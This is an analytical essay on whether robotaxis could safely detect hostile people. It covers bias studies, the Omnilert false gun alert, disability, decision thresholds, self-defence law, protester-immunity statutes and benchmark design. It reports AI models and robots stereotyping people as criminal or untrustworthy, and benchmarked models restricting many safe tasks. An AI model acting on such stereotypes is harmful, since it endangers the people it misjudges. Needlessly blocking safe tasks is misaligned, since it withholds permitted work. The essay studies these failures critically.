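A designer could remove race from the data and still leave in information about the neighbourhood. In *Dangerous enough* (Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2010), 55 students played the same game against two sets of backgrounds. One set showed ordinary places such as parks and apartment buildings, and the other showed run-down buildings, graffiti and inner-city streets.

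With ordinary backgrounds, the students needed less evidence to shoot Black men than White men. The gap almost vanished with the run-down backgrounds because the students' threshold for shooting White men fell from 0.04 to −0.06, while their threshold for shooting Black men barely changed.

A company that checked only for a racial gap would have preferred the second result, though it was no better for Black men and worse for White men. *Dangerous enough* also cites a study of police in Indiana and Florida, who used more force on Black suspects than on White ones. The difference disappeared once researchers accounted for neighbourhood disadvantage. That may help explain the officers' behaviour, but people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods still faced more force.

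Time of day can have the same effect. If most attacks in the training data happened after midnight, a model might raise the threat score of everyone out at 3 am, including cleaners and nurses walking home.

### Models asked who looks dangerous

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight vision-language models 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. Nine of the multiple-choice questions concerned crime and security, such as whether the person posed a threat, or whether they looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. Eight of the nine cannot be answered from a face, so the correct response was "Cannot tell". The ninth was about objects that could be mistaken for a weapon, and the correct answer was "No".

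GPT-5.2 gave the correct response to 86% of these questions, Qwen3-VL to 46% and Llama 3.2 to 7%. Answering "No" when asked whether someone was a threat also counted as an error, so Llama 3.2 didn't necessarily accuse 93% of the people it was shown. But a model that confidently judges people harmless from their faces could just as easily judge them dangerous.

Differences between groups were small on average. On the crime and security questions, the gap in unfavourable answers was 2.1 percentage points by race, 1.8 by sex and 1.2 by age. Khazaie and colleagues warn that a small gap can still be a large ratio. On the healthcare questions, one model gave unfavourable answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a ninefold difference.

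Their warning is right, but the example depends on very few answers. With 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is about one answer, and a second unfavourable answer would have cut the ratio roughly in half. The photographs also show different people, with different expressions and lighting, so race is not the only thing that varies.

The wording of a question can prevent a model from answering "unknown". *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested five models by having them choose one of 32 occupations, including "Criminal", for the person in each image. The instructions told the models to choose "despite the limited context". Models that recognised the same turban could still choose different occupations. A robotaxi company would force a similar guess if it made its software label everyone either "hostile" or "harmless".

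Models also seem to associate certain looks with criminality. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked them to alter photographs so that people appeared to have, or not to have, a criminal record. A separate classifier could tell the two sets apart well above chance, so the changes followed a pattern. This suggests that the models contain a stereotype that a badly worded question could bring out, though it doesn't show that they would call a particular pedestrian a criminal.

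Hundt and colleagues have tested robots controlled by such models. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), a simulated robot arm sorted blocks with faces on them. When told to pick out the criminal, it chose Black men about 10% more often than White men, although the right response was to do nothing. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), the team described people to language models. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Those models are now old, and the best current ones would probably refuse more often, but a company might still put a small, cheap model in a delivery robot.

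### The person who reviews the alert

Human review is the usual safeguard against such errors, but it failed one evening in October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns, and the software flagged the bag from the Doritos that a student, Taki Allen, had just eaten after football practice.

The Banner reports that Omnilert's reviewers thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. The district's security staff saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not know this and told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called for support. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Allen, who was 16, told the television station WBAL that about eight police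 cars arrived. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said. Officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found nothing.

Omnilert said the process had "functioned as intended". Its spokesman thought the object in the image still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen, who saw the image afterwards, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The reviewers' task was harder than Allen's because the software had already flagged the object as a possible gun. A robotaxi employee who opens a video marked "hostile" would have the same disadvantage.

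One case cannot show whether the system flags some groups of students more than others, but it does show that a correct human decision is useless if it doesn't reach everyone who received the alert. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, whose head reports no false positives. But a large camera network will produce some. If each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras raised one false alarm every ten years, reviewers would still get about two a day.

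Training may make reviewers more accurate. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) gave the shooting game to 237 police officers and 127 civilians. The officers distinguished guns from other objects better than the civilians. All groups took about 15 thousandths of a second longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, but only the civilians clearly needed less evidence to shoot Black men than White men. This suggests that training helps people overrule a first impression, although the difference in bias between the groups was not significant overall.

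In a newer experiment, reported in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026) tested 208 German officers and 237 civilians with pictures of White and Arab men. Both groups needed less evidence to report a gun when the man was Arab, and the officers were no less biased than the civilians. As in some American studies, the difference appeared only with armed men. The officers also rated Arab faces as less trustworthy than White ones, by a wider margin than the civilians did. Stelter and colleagues describe earlier findings on police as mixed, with some studies finding no bias and one finding a bias in favour of Black men.

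More time might prevent some biased mistakes. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, racial bias tends to appear as wrong decisions when players have 0.63 seconds, and as slower decisions when they have 0.85. Staff watching a robotaxi's cameras usually have much longer. But they also see the street and the person's clothes, know the time of day, and judge behaviour that is more ambiguous than a phone in someone's hand.

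### Disability and mental illness

A person's body or behaviour can be unusual for reasons that have nothing to do with hostility.

| What the sensors record | Possible cause | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking hands | Parkinson's disease, cold, low blood sugar | Agitation |
| Lurching walk | Cerebral palsy, a stroke, an artificial leg | Drunkenness or a lunge |
| Pacing, rocking or flapping hands | Autism, distress | Preparing to attack |
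| No response to a spoken order | Deafness, another language, psychosis | Defiance |

Misreading a deaf person's silence is especially dangerous, because a system may treat it as a reason to escalate. In Oklahoma City in 2017, police shot dead a deaf man who was holding a metal pipe, while neighbours shouted that he couldn't hear. A car or security robot that gives a spoken order should also show it in writing and with lights.

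Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines police sending a drone into an abandoned building after a report of trespassers. The trespassers are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. Allowing the drone to respond only to visible acts would not have protected her, because she was shooting at him, though only with pellets.

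Colledanchise also cites two real shootings in which police made similar mistakes. In Sweden, three officers killed a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. In the other, an officer fired at an autistic man, believing he was holding his therapist hostage. The man was holding a toy truck, and the bullet hit the therapist. Colledanchise places this shooting in California, but it happened in North Miami, Florida, in 2016.

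Few studies report error rates for disabled people. *FairLens* groups faces by sex, race and age, and *InsightBoard* groups its sample by skin tone and age, so neither can show whether a model misclassifies a tremor.

More training data doesn't always help, either. Jutta Treviranus, who researches inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing driverless-car models with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models chose to drive through the junction and hit her. After further training on people in wheelchairs, they made the same choice with greater confidence, presumably because nearly all the new examples moved forwards. A hostility detector trained on more disabled people could likewise become more confident in misjudging those who move differently from the rest.

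### Fifty cars a day

Even a detector with the same false-alarm rate for everyone would burden some people more than others. Suppose 50 robotaxis a day pass a man who sleeps beside their route. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the fleet flags him once a day on average. Halving the rate to 1% reduces this to once every two days.

| | Cars a day | Flags a year at 2% | Flags a year at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
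| Office worker | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Man sleeping by the route | 50 | 365 | 183 |

The detector's false-alarm rate for the man would have to be 0.08% for him to be flagged no more often than the office worker is at a rate of 2%. He also has less chance of avoiding the cars, because he lives where they drive.

An average rate of false alarms may hide repeated errors about the same people. All the cars run the same software, so if one misreads a man's blankets or way of walking, the next will probably do the same. A rate of 2% could mean that the fleet flags everybody on one pass in 50, or that it flags one person in 50 on every pass and never flags anyone else. In the second case, a man whom the cars pass 50 times a day would be flagged either 50 times or never. A company that counts encounters but not the number of different people involved cannot tell these situations apart, but identifying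 people from one pass to the next would mean tracking them.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to remove cues about appearance. A company could reduce each person to a moving skeleton of points before the data reaches the hostility detector, which would hide skin colour, clothing and most of the face. But a tremor or a limp would still show, and would make up a larger share of the remaining information. The location and time of day would also remain unless the company removed them. Hiding clothing would discard some useful cues, such as a high-visibility jacket that suggests the man stepping in front of the car is a road worker. Without that cue, the detector might flag more road workers.

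A company could instead require equal false-alarm rates. Suppose a detector flags 4% of 9,000 harmless people in one group and 12% of 1,000 in another, for 480 false alarms in all. Raising the threshold for the second group until its rate is also 4% reduces the total to 400, though the detector will miss more attackers from that group. Lowering the threshold for the first group until its rate is also 12% increases the total to 1,200. Either change makes the rates equal, so a company also needs a limit on the total number of false alarms.

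Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the car to work out which group each person belongs to, and the EU's ban on using biometric data to deduce race would probably rule this out there. Engineers could instead try to equalise the rates during training, using labelled test data, so that the car never has to classify anyone by race. They would still have to choose which groups to compare, because equal rates for Black and White people could hide a high rate for Black teenagers or for White men who sleep outdoors.

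Even if the false-alarm rate is the same everywhere, a flag is more likely to be wrong where hostile people are rarer. Staff who gave every flag the same weight would be much more unfair to people in safer places.

Auditing by group is worth doing whatever else a company tries, because the other remedies depend on knowing who gets flagged. But auditing small groups takes large samples, and street footage rarely shows whether someone is deaf, autistic or homeless. A company could pay disabled people and people who have slept rough to take part in tests and say which situations worry them. This would uncover problems no one had thought to label, though it would not reliably measure how often these groups are flagged across the whole city.

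The audit also has to record what the reviewer decided about each flag, whether anyone called the police, and what the police did. An audit of Omnilert's software alone would have counted Allen's snack bag as one false alarm, the same as an alert that a reviewer dismissed before anyone acted on it.

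## What each kind of error costs

A false alarm does almost no harm if the car only sends a video to staff, but it can kill someone if the car drives forward. For each action the car might take, the table shows who is most likely to suffer if the person outside belongs to the group at the top of the column. "Push forward" means moving slowly towards or past someone close enough to touch the car.

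| Action | Person in distress | Harasser | Protester | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Ill person, if nobody calls for help | Passenger, through fear and delay | Passenger, through delay | Passenger, if the windows fail |
| Speak | Ill person, if the voice frightens them | Passenger, if the reply amuses him | Hardly anyone | Passenger, if it enrages him |
| Record | Ill person, through loss of privacy | Hardly anyone | Protester, if police obtain the video | Hardly anyone |
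| Call an operator | Hardly anyone | Company, through staff time | Company, through staff time | Passenger, if staff only watch |
| Call police | Ill person, if officers use force | Harasser, if officers overreact | Protester, if the protest is lawful | Bystanders, if officers use force |
| Back away | Ill person, who loses help or goes under a wheel | People behind the car | People behind the car | People behind the car |
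| Push forward | Ill person | Harasser | Protester | Attacker and anyone beside him |

The passenger usually suffers if the car waits when it should have moved, and somebody outside suffers if it moves when it should have waited. The company chooses the rule for when the car waits or moves, but it is directly affected only when its staff answer needless calls, although it may have to pay compensation later. Passengers at least chose to get into the car, while a man who sleeps beside its route made no such choice and meets the fleet's cars far more often than they do.

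The table has no column for a bystander who has seen a child crawl under the car. If the car moves forward or backward, the child is likely to suffer most.

### How sure the car should be

Suppose that, compared with waiting, an action gains B if the person is hostile and costs C if he is not. If the probability that he is hostile is p, the action gains on average

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is more than 0 when p is greater than

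C ÷ (B + C).

The values of B and C here are illustrative, with a serious injury to a harmless person counted as 10,000. If pushing past a close pedestrian seriously injures one harmless person in ten, C is 1,000. Car windows usually hold, so getting away mostly spares the passenger some frightening minutes, and B might be 10. The car should push forward only if the probability that the person is hostile is above about 99%. Calling an operator about a harmless person wastes a minute or two of somebody's time, so C might be 0.1, while B might be 5 for calling about a hostile one. The car should therefore call whenever the probability is above about 2%.

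| Action and circumstances | B | C | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an operator | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Call an operator when staff are overloaded | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Back into a clear road, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Back into a busier road, with a 1 in 1,000 risk | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Push past a close pedestrian | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Push past while attackers are breaking in | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

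The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. If a company has overestimated C, the harm from pushing forward, by a factor of ten, correcting the error lowers the threshold only from 99% to 91%. The danger to the passenger can make a bigger difference. In the last row, an attacker who gets in would seriously injure the passenger one time in ten, which raises B to 1,000.

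C is an average over all the harmless people who might set off the alarm. If one in 100 of them is trying to report a child under the car, and backing away would seriously injure the child, these cases alone add 100 to C. The threshold for backing into a clear road then rises from 9% to 91%, so a camera that could see under the car would be very useful.

The cost of calling the police is hard to estimate, because officers may arrive with guns drawn, as they did for Taki Allen. If one mistaken call in 1,000 ended in a serious injury, C would be 10. With B also at 10, the threshold would be 50%. Having an operator look at the video first costs 0.1, so it makes sense to have staff call the police rather than software.

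The figures for pushing forward also leave out harm to the attacker. Suppose pushing forward seriously injures one attacker in ten, and his injury counts for a hundredth as much as a harmless person's. The average harm to him is then 10, which cancels the whole gain in the ordinary case. If B is 0, pushing forward isn't justified, however likely it is that the person is an attacker.

### How sure several cues could make it

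In the earlier examples, the assumed rate of hostility was 0.2% among people who come right up to a stopped robotaxi. The rate would be much lower among everyone who passes close to one. Suppose it is one in 100,000, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 encounters, the detector would have a 95% chance of flagging the one hostile person, and it would also flag about 1,000 harmless people, or 1% of the rest.

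A company could require several cues, such as a blow, a threat and an attempt to open the door. If the cues are independent and have the same error rates, each one multiplies the odds that the person is hostile by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. The table shows the results for a fleet with 4 million close encounters a week, or ten for each of 400,000 rides.

| Cues present | Hostile people a week | Harmless people a week | Probability of hostility |
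|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 40,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 36 | 400 | 8% |
| 3 | 34 | 4 | 90% |
| 4 | 33 | 0.04 | 99.9% |

It takes two cues to justify even a call to an operator, and staff would get two to three such calls an hour. Three cues would justify backing into a clear road, but not pushing forward. Pushing forward on three cues would gain the fleet 34 × 10, or 340, each week and lose it 4 × 1,000, or 4,000. It would also seriously injure about 21 harmless people a year. By comparison, Waymo's whole record to June 2026 includes only seven crashes that injured pedestrians.

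A fourth cue would take the probability past 99%, which would justify pushing forward if the harm to the attacker counted for nothing. But this assumes the cues are independent, meaning that a harmless person who sets off one is no more likely than other harmless people to set off the next. Real cues often have the same cause. A man who has seen a child under the car, or who has very low blood sugar, may hit the bonnet, shout, pull at the door and refuse to move. If the software misjudges where somebody's arms are, that one error may also make it report both a blow and a grab at the door.

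Suppose one harmless encounter in 10,000 involves a frantic person who sets off every cue, while each cue's overall false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The probability of hostility is then 4.4% after two cues and 7.8% after three, and a fourth doesn't raise it further. Two cues still justify a call, but three no longer justify backing away, let alone pushing forward.

The call is also worth making because hostile and frantic people both need a human's attention. In this example, only one in 13 people who set off three cues is hostile, but about 99% are either hostile or frantic.

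Six minutes of punches and threats to kill gave Waymo's staff far better evidence about Doug Fulop's attacker than three quick cues would have, and left little doubt that he was hostile. The staff still had to weigh the danger to the passengers against the danger to the attacker and anyone nearby, and the law on self-defence requires a similar judgement.

### When a human driver may flee

English courts have dealt with several drivers who injured or endangered people while escaping. One was Willer, whose earlier case the Court of Appeal discussed in *R v Conway* (1988). A gang of 20 to 30 youths surrounded his car. Some threatened to kill him and his passenger, and one attacked a passenger inside the car. Willer escaped by driving over the pavement and through a gap at about 10 miles an hour. The court in his case held that a jury should have considered whether circumstances had forced him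 to do so.

Conway was mistaken about the danger he faced. By his account, two plainclothes police officers ran towards his car, and his passenger, who had recently escaped a shooting, screamed at him to drive off. Conway sped away because he thought the men had come to kill the passenger. The judges quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the jury had no chance to consider this defence, though they thought the jury would probably have convicted him anyway.

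The rule known as "duress of circumstances" covers a driver who acts to avoid death or serious injury to himself or someone else. It applies only if his fear was reasonable and a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. In *Regina v Cairns*, a youth threw himself onto the bonnet of a car that a group had surrounded, and the driver drove off and injured him. The court held that the threat did not have to be real, as long as the driver genuinely and reasonably believed it was.

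The excuse of necessity also has a time limit. The judgment in *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown* cites the case of a man who fled a pub car park while people kicked his car, then drove a mile and a half or more to his home. The judge accepted that necessity could excuse part of the journey. A robotaxi could easily stay within this limit by returning to normal driving as soon as it was clear of the danger.

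In England, a person can claim self-defence based on an honest belief in a threat, even if the belief is unreasonable and the threat doesn't involve serious injury. But the force must be reasonable in the circumstances as the person believed them to be. Most American states also require the belief itself to be reasonable.

*Comparing Self-Defence and Necessity in English and South African Law* (2019) analyses *R v Riddell* (2017), in which a woman drove off in her own car without paying a minicab driver. He followed, stopped in front of her and stood in the road. She edged forward into his knees several times, then accelerated while he was sitting on her bonnet. He fell off and suffered a cut finger and bruises. The judges accepted that self-defence could apply to dangerous driving. According to the Law Gazette, they thought it would be wrong to allow the defence to someone who drives off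 to avoid injury but deny it to someone who uses the car to "nudge someone away". But they upheld her conviction because nothing the man had done justified her response.

Even a well-founded fear doesn't justify every manoeuvre. In *Forrester v Leckey* (2005), rioters had attacked police vehicles for up to three hours with bricks, fireworks and steel poles. As the police withdrew, one officer drove onto the pavement towards a crowd. The trial judge accepted that he had good reason to fear death or serious injury, but convicted him. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland ordered a new trial because the judge had not clearly decided whether the officer's response was unreasonable.

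A human driver whose windows were breaking, as Sherman Watson's were, could probably raise both defences in England. A driver who ran into the men asking Amina Green for her phone number would have a much weaker case, closer to Riddell's. South African law requires force in self-defence to be directed at the attacker, so a driver there who hit a bystander while escaping would need a different defence.

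### Laws that shield drivers who hit protesters

By the end of May 2026, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana and Oklahoma had passed laws limiting the liability of drivers who hit people during protests or other blockades, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *US Protest Law Tracker*. The tracker also listed pending bills in Congress, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri and New Jersey.

Oklahoma's law followed a 2020 incident in Tulsa, where a man drove a pickup truck through a crowd protesting the killing of George Floyd. NewsWest 9 reports that protesters threw things at the truck and damaged it, and that one man fell from an overpass and was paralysed. Talking Points Memo's *Oklahoma Gives Criminal Immunity To Drivers Who 'Unintentionally' Run Over Protesters* reports that the driver said he and his family had feared for their lives, and that prosecutors did not charge him. This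 suggests that existing law already gave frightened drivers some protection.

According to Land Line's *Oklahoma law penalizes highway protests*, Oklahoma legislator Kevin West argued that people fleeing a riot should not be prosecuted for protecting themselves, their families or their property. ICNL fears that such laws encourage violence against protesters. The sponsor of a bill in Congress said it would "allow Americans to run over" people protesting in the street.

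The four laws differ considerably:

| | Oklahoma | Iowa | Louisiana | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | "Motor vehicle operator" | "Driver" | "Operator" | Any defendant |
| Against | Criminal and civil liability | Civil liability | Civil liability | Civil liability |
| Required fear | Death or serious injury to the operator | None | Death or serious harm to the operator or passengers | None |
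| Injured person | Anyone hit during an escape from a riot | Someone blocking traffic in a protest, riot or disorderly conduct | Pedestrian illegally blocking a road | Participant in a riot |
| Main limit | Due care and no intent to injure | Due care, and no valid permit for the protest | No intentional acts | Proof that the person took part |

The Iowa Code's *Immunity from civil liability for certain vehicle operators* (2025) may change less than it seems to, because a driver who takes due care is not negligent anyway. The law excludes protesters who have a valid permit for the street where the injury happened, although the ACLU of Iowa objected that it applies even to protesters with a permit. The group is right that the law can apply to people lawfully in the street who needed no permit.

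The definition of a riot matters most in Florida. Under the Florida Statutes' *Affrays; Riots; Routs; Unlawful Assemblies* (2024), a riot requires at least three people acting together, so one man attacking a car would not count as a riot. In June 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that, to be rioting, a person must also engage in violence or intend to help others do so. A peaceful marcher hit by a car during a riot could therefore still sue.

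### Whether a company could use these defences

None of these laws seems to have been written for robotaxis. Florida's would be the easiest for a company to use, because it protects any defendant and doesn't require anyone to have been afraid. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 383* (2024) covers danger to passengers, but only if the operator reasonably believes that the danger exists. It also excludes intentional acts, and a company that had programmed its cars to force their way out would struggle to argue that the result was unintentional.

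The Oklahoma Statutes' *Liability of motor vehicle operator fleeing from a riot* (2023) covers only danger to the operator. If a driverless car's operator is the company, the people in danger are the passengers, and the statute doesn't cover them. Some states' traffic laws treat the driving software or its owner as the operator, but that doesn't settle whose fear a court should consider.

The English defences raise the same problem, because software has no honest belief and cannot panic. A court might look instead at what the company knew when it chose the rule. If the company knew that its detector flagged 1,000 harmless people for each hostile one, it could hardly claim that it honestly believed a flagged person was hostile. Even the 90% probability after three cues would be a poor defence if the company's engineers knew that the cues were not independent.

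Duress of circumstances is an especially poor fit for a company that writes its rule months in advance. *Comparing Self-Defence and Necessity in English and South African Law* quotes the scholar Freer, who explains that duress excuses a person who has done wrong under pressure, whereas self-defence is commonly regarded as a justification. The company is not under that kind of pressure. Self-defence applies to it more easily, because if protecting a passenger with reasonable force is right, it may not matter much whether a driver or a distant member of staff does it.

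In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The rules on police force assume "human decision-making about immediate human threats", the law professor Elizabeth Joh said in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*. *Policing Police Robots* points out that people controlled the robot throughout and that it could make no decisions of its own. A robotaxi that decided for itself to push someone aside would depart further from that assumption.

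### Whether a car may endanger an attacker

After the attack on Fulop, SFist asked whether the car should have tried to escape even if it risked hitting the man or another pedestrian. There is a serious case that it should have. A taxi driver may use reasonable force to save his passengers, and it seems unfair for people to lose that protection because they chose a car without a driver. They also cannot drive away themselves, because the company gives them no control over the car. An attacker can usually step aside, but the passengers cannot safely get out.

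Courts could reasonably hold the company to a higher standard than a frightened person. They make allowances for frightened people because someone defending himself cannot "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs, in the words of an earlier judgment quoted in *Forrester v Leckey*. Engineers writing a rule in an office can weigh it, and they have time to consult doctors and lawyers. A bad rule could also repeat a single driver's mistake across 3,000 cars.

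The man hitting the car may also be defending himself. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) argues that a person can be justified in using force against a robot even when both have behaved reasonably, partly because bystanders may not know what the robot can do. *Self-Defense Against Robots*, by Froomkin and Colangelo, considers when Americans may use force against robots that threaten them or seem to. If a robotaxi creeps towards a man and he hits it to make it stop, the blow is poor evidence that he is hostile. If the car then pushes forward, it could give him a lawful reason to hit it again.

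Passengers could abuse the power too. A reader commenting on The Autopian's article asked whether a phone thief who got into a robotaxi could use it as a weapon against the people chasing him. The thief could truthfully report that angry strangers were hitting the windows.

An article from Common Dreams (2022) recommends banning police robots from using any force against people, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing them". This would be a sensible rule for security robots that have nobody to rescue. An absolute ban is harder to defend for robotaxis, because a passenger's life may occasionally depend on the car moving.

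The strongest case for an exception is an attack like Watson's, with the windows already broken and a trained specialist watching live. The specialist can form an honest belief about the danger, judge how much force is reasonable and answer for the decision afterwards, so existing law suits her much better than it suits software. She should still try reversing the car first. If the space behind it is clear and nobody is underneath, she can rescue the passenger without hitting anyone and won't need a defence for using force.

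The Autopian argues that the public, not companies, should set the "thresholds of danger". That seems right for deciding when a car may push forward, because legislators can represent pedestrians as well as passengers. But companies shouldn't have to wait for a new law before letting trained staff back a car into an empty street.

Letting the passenger decide would create a different problem. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, warns in Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety but legal experts warn of liability risks* that controls such as a panic button could expose riders to liability, especially if they are drunk. A button that calls a specialist would carry less of that risk than one that moves the car.

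## How a system could be tested

No company appears to have published error rates for a robotaxi that tries to recognise attackers. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether such a car would meet the thresholds for calling the police or backing away. Researchers have some of what they need to measure them, but somebody would have to build the rest.

| Part of the test | Already available | Still to be built |
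|---|---|---|
| Matched scenes | Pairs showing emergencies and street fights | Pairs showing people close to a robotaxi |
| Scores for actions | Benchmarks for robots that follow instructions | Scores for harm to bystanders and riders' safety |
| Human yardstick | Experiments with police and camera operators | Drivers and remote staff judging the same clips |
| Places to test | Simulators, closed courses, fleet recordings | Shared attack scenarios and access for outsiders |

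### The same movement with two meanings

A test could consist entirely of paired recordings in which an actor performs the same action, once as a hostile person and once as a harmless one. For example, he might slap a car window with both palms, in one recording because he is trying to break in and in the other because he has just watched a child crawl under the car. If the blows look and sound the same, software can tell the recordings apart only from other evidence, such as the child's approach a few seconds earlier or the words the man shouts.

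| Movement | Hostile scene | Harmless scene | Evidence that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the window | Trying to break in | Warning about a child | The child's approach, the words |
| Stands in the way | Trapping the passenger | Confused after a fall | The fall, the reply to a question |
| Raises a dark object | Pistol | Phone | The object's shape |
| Pulls the door handle | Robber | Rider at the wrong car | What he does when it stays locked |

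Accidental clues could spoil the pairs of hostile and harmless scenes. An actor may hit harder when he plays the attacker, or the crew may film most of the attacks at night. For pairs in which only the context differs, the designers should therefore make extra clips that show the movement alone. The right answer for these clips is "cannot tell". If software forced to guess is right clearly more than half the time, the clips still contain a clue.

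Each actor should play both the hostile and the harmless part in the same clothes. The cast should vary in race, age and sex, and include disabled people whose movements a detector might misread. If 12 actors each performed four movements in a hostile and a harmless version, on two streets, by day and by night, the crew would record 384 scenes.

Software should get credit for a pair only when it judges both scenes correctly. A program that always answers "hostile" gets half the scenes right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

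*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest existing test for robots. It has 1,632 tasks, and most of its single images appear with several different instructions, so the right response can differ for the same image. But the "harmful intent" in these tasks seems to be that of the person instructing the robot, not of a stranger approaching it.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

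In a staged scene, the script specifies what is happening. Annotators are still useful, because their answers show how much a viewer could tell from the clip. Real recordings have no script, and sometimes nobody finds out what the person wanted.

Benchmark designers usually remove scenes that people cannot agree on. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, had five people label each scene and dropped the scenes that got too little agreement. Cui and colleagues had specialists re-examine disputed answers, and removed 65 of their 1,697 original tasks. Removing disputed scenes is reasonable when each question needs one right answer, but it would make a hostility test too easy, because a clip that divides annotators is probably one where the car should ask a person for help.

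When annotators disagree about whether a person is hostile, the designers could use the fraction who say he is as the label. If 12 of 25 annotators think a man is hostile, the label is 0.48. The software gives its own probability that he is hostile, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the label. The penalty is 0.22 for an answer of 0.95 and 0.0004 for an answer of 0.5.

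Testers should also record which annotators disagreed. Suppose that 20 of the 25 annotators have no experience of cerebral palsy, and 12 of them see a lurching man as hostile. The other five have the condition, and none of them sees him as hostile. The average of 0.48 would hide that the people who know most about the movement all think it is harmless. Annotators need fair pay and the right to skip violent footage.

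Professional drivers and remote assistance staff should judge the same clips as the software, with the same views and time limits. DARPA planned a similar comparison for its NEED project. However, people's judgments are often close to chance, so outperforming them wouldn't be enough to make software fit to control a car.

A second experiment could test whether the software's wording misleads staff. Half the staff would see harmless clips marked "possible hostile person", and the other half would see the same clips marked "adult struck window". If the true rates of calling the police were 30% and 20%, about 290 independent judgements in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference that large would be a strong reason to have the software report only acts.

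### Scoring what the car does

The test has to score the car's action as well as the software's label. If the software mistakes the worried bystander for an attacker but keeps the car still and calls a member of staff, the child is safe despite the wrong label. The child may die if the software labels the bystander correctly and then backs the car away because a worried man poses no threat.

Cui and colleagues test models in stages. A model first chooses a type of response, such as carrying on, refusing, asking a question or handing over to a person. It then identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action. It passes only if every part that applies is right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the longer sequences. GPT-6 Astra often chose the right response and identified the risk but proposed an inadequate action. In sequences that called for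 extra precautions, this happened in 27.1% of the cases where it got the first two parts right.

The benchmark also measures too much caution separately from too little. In the sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 carried on without a needed safeguard 3.4% of the time but restricted a safe task 42.1% of the time. Two small models that Cui and colleagues trained on safety examples never carried on without a needed safeguard, but they restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks. A test that counted only missing safeguards would have ranked those two models first.

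For a robotaxi, the test could use four measures, each of which a company could make look better than it should:

| Measure | How to count it | How to flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to harmless people | Serious injuries, real or simulated, per million encounters | Use test pedestrians who always step aside |
| Time until a threatened rider is safe | From the first threat until car and attacker are apart | Leave out attacks that end badly |
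| Calls to staff | Number per 1,000 rides | Set the threshold so high that staff miss attacks |
| Results by group | The other three measures for each group | Merge small groups into one |

Averages would hide the worst attacks, so the second measure should include the slowest tenth of rescues. The time was about six minutes in Fulop's case and about ten in Watson's. The cost formula could combine the first three measures into one score, but a company should also publish them separately, because people will disagree about how to weigh a frightened passenger against an injured pedestrian.

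### Why accuracy can choose the wrong detector

Half of the matched scenes show hostile people, but almost everyone a robotaxi meets is harmless. A detector that is more accurate than another in the test can therefore be less accurate on the street. The figures below are for invented detectors and use the earlier assumption that 20 of 10,000 people who come right up to a car are hostile.

| Detector | Accuracy on matched scenes | Accuracy on the street | Hostile people caught | False alarms |
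|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 92.5% | 94.99% | 18 | 499 |
| 40% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 69.95% | 99.78% | 8 | 10 |
| Never flags anyone | 50% | 99.80% | 0 | 0 |

The first detector ranks well ahead of the others on matched scenes but last on the street, where the program that never flags anyone ranks first. If the car will act without human approval, the second detector could be the best choice, because nearly half of its alarms are correct. If an alarm only sends video to staff, the first may be better, since it catches ten more attackers. A company should report sensitivity and specificity, then calculate how many alarms to expect where the cars will drive.

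### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless encounters. Its true false-alarm rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no false alarms is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that value is about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company therefore needs about 30,000 harmless encounters without a single false alarm. If a few occur, it needs more:

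| False alarms seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

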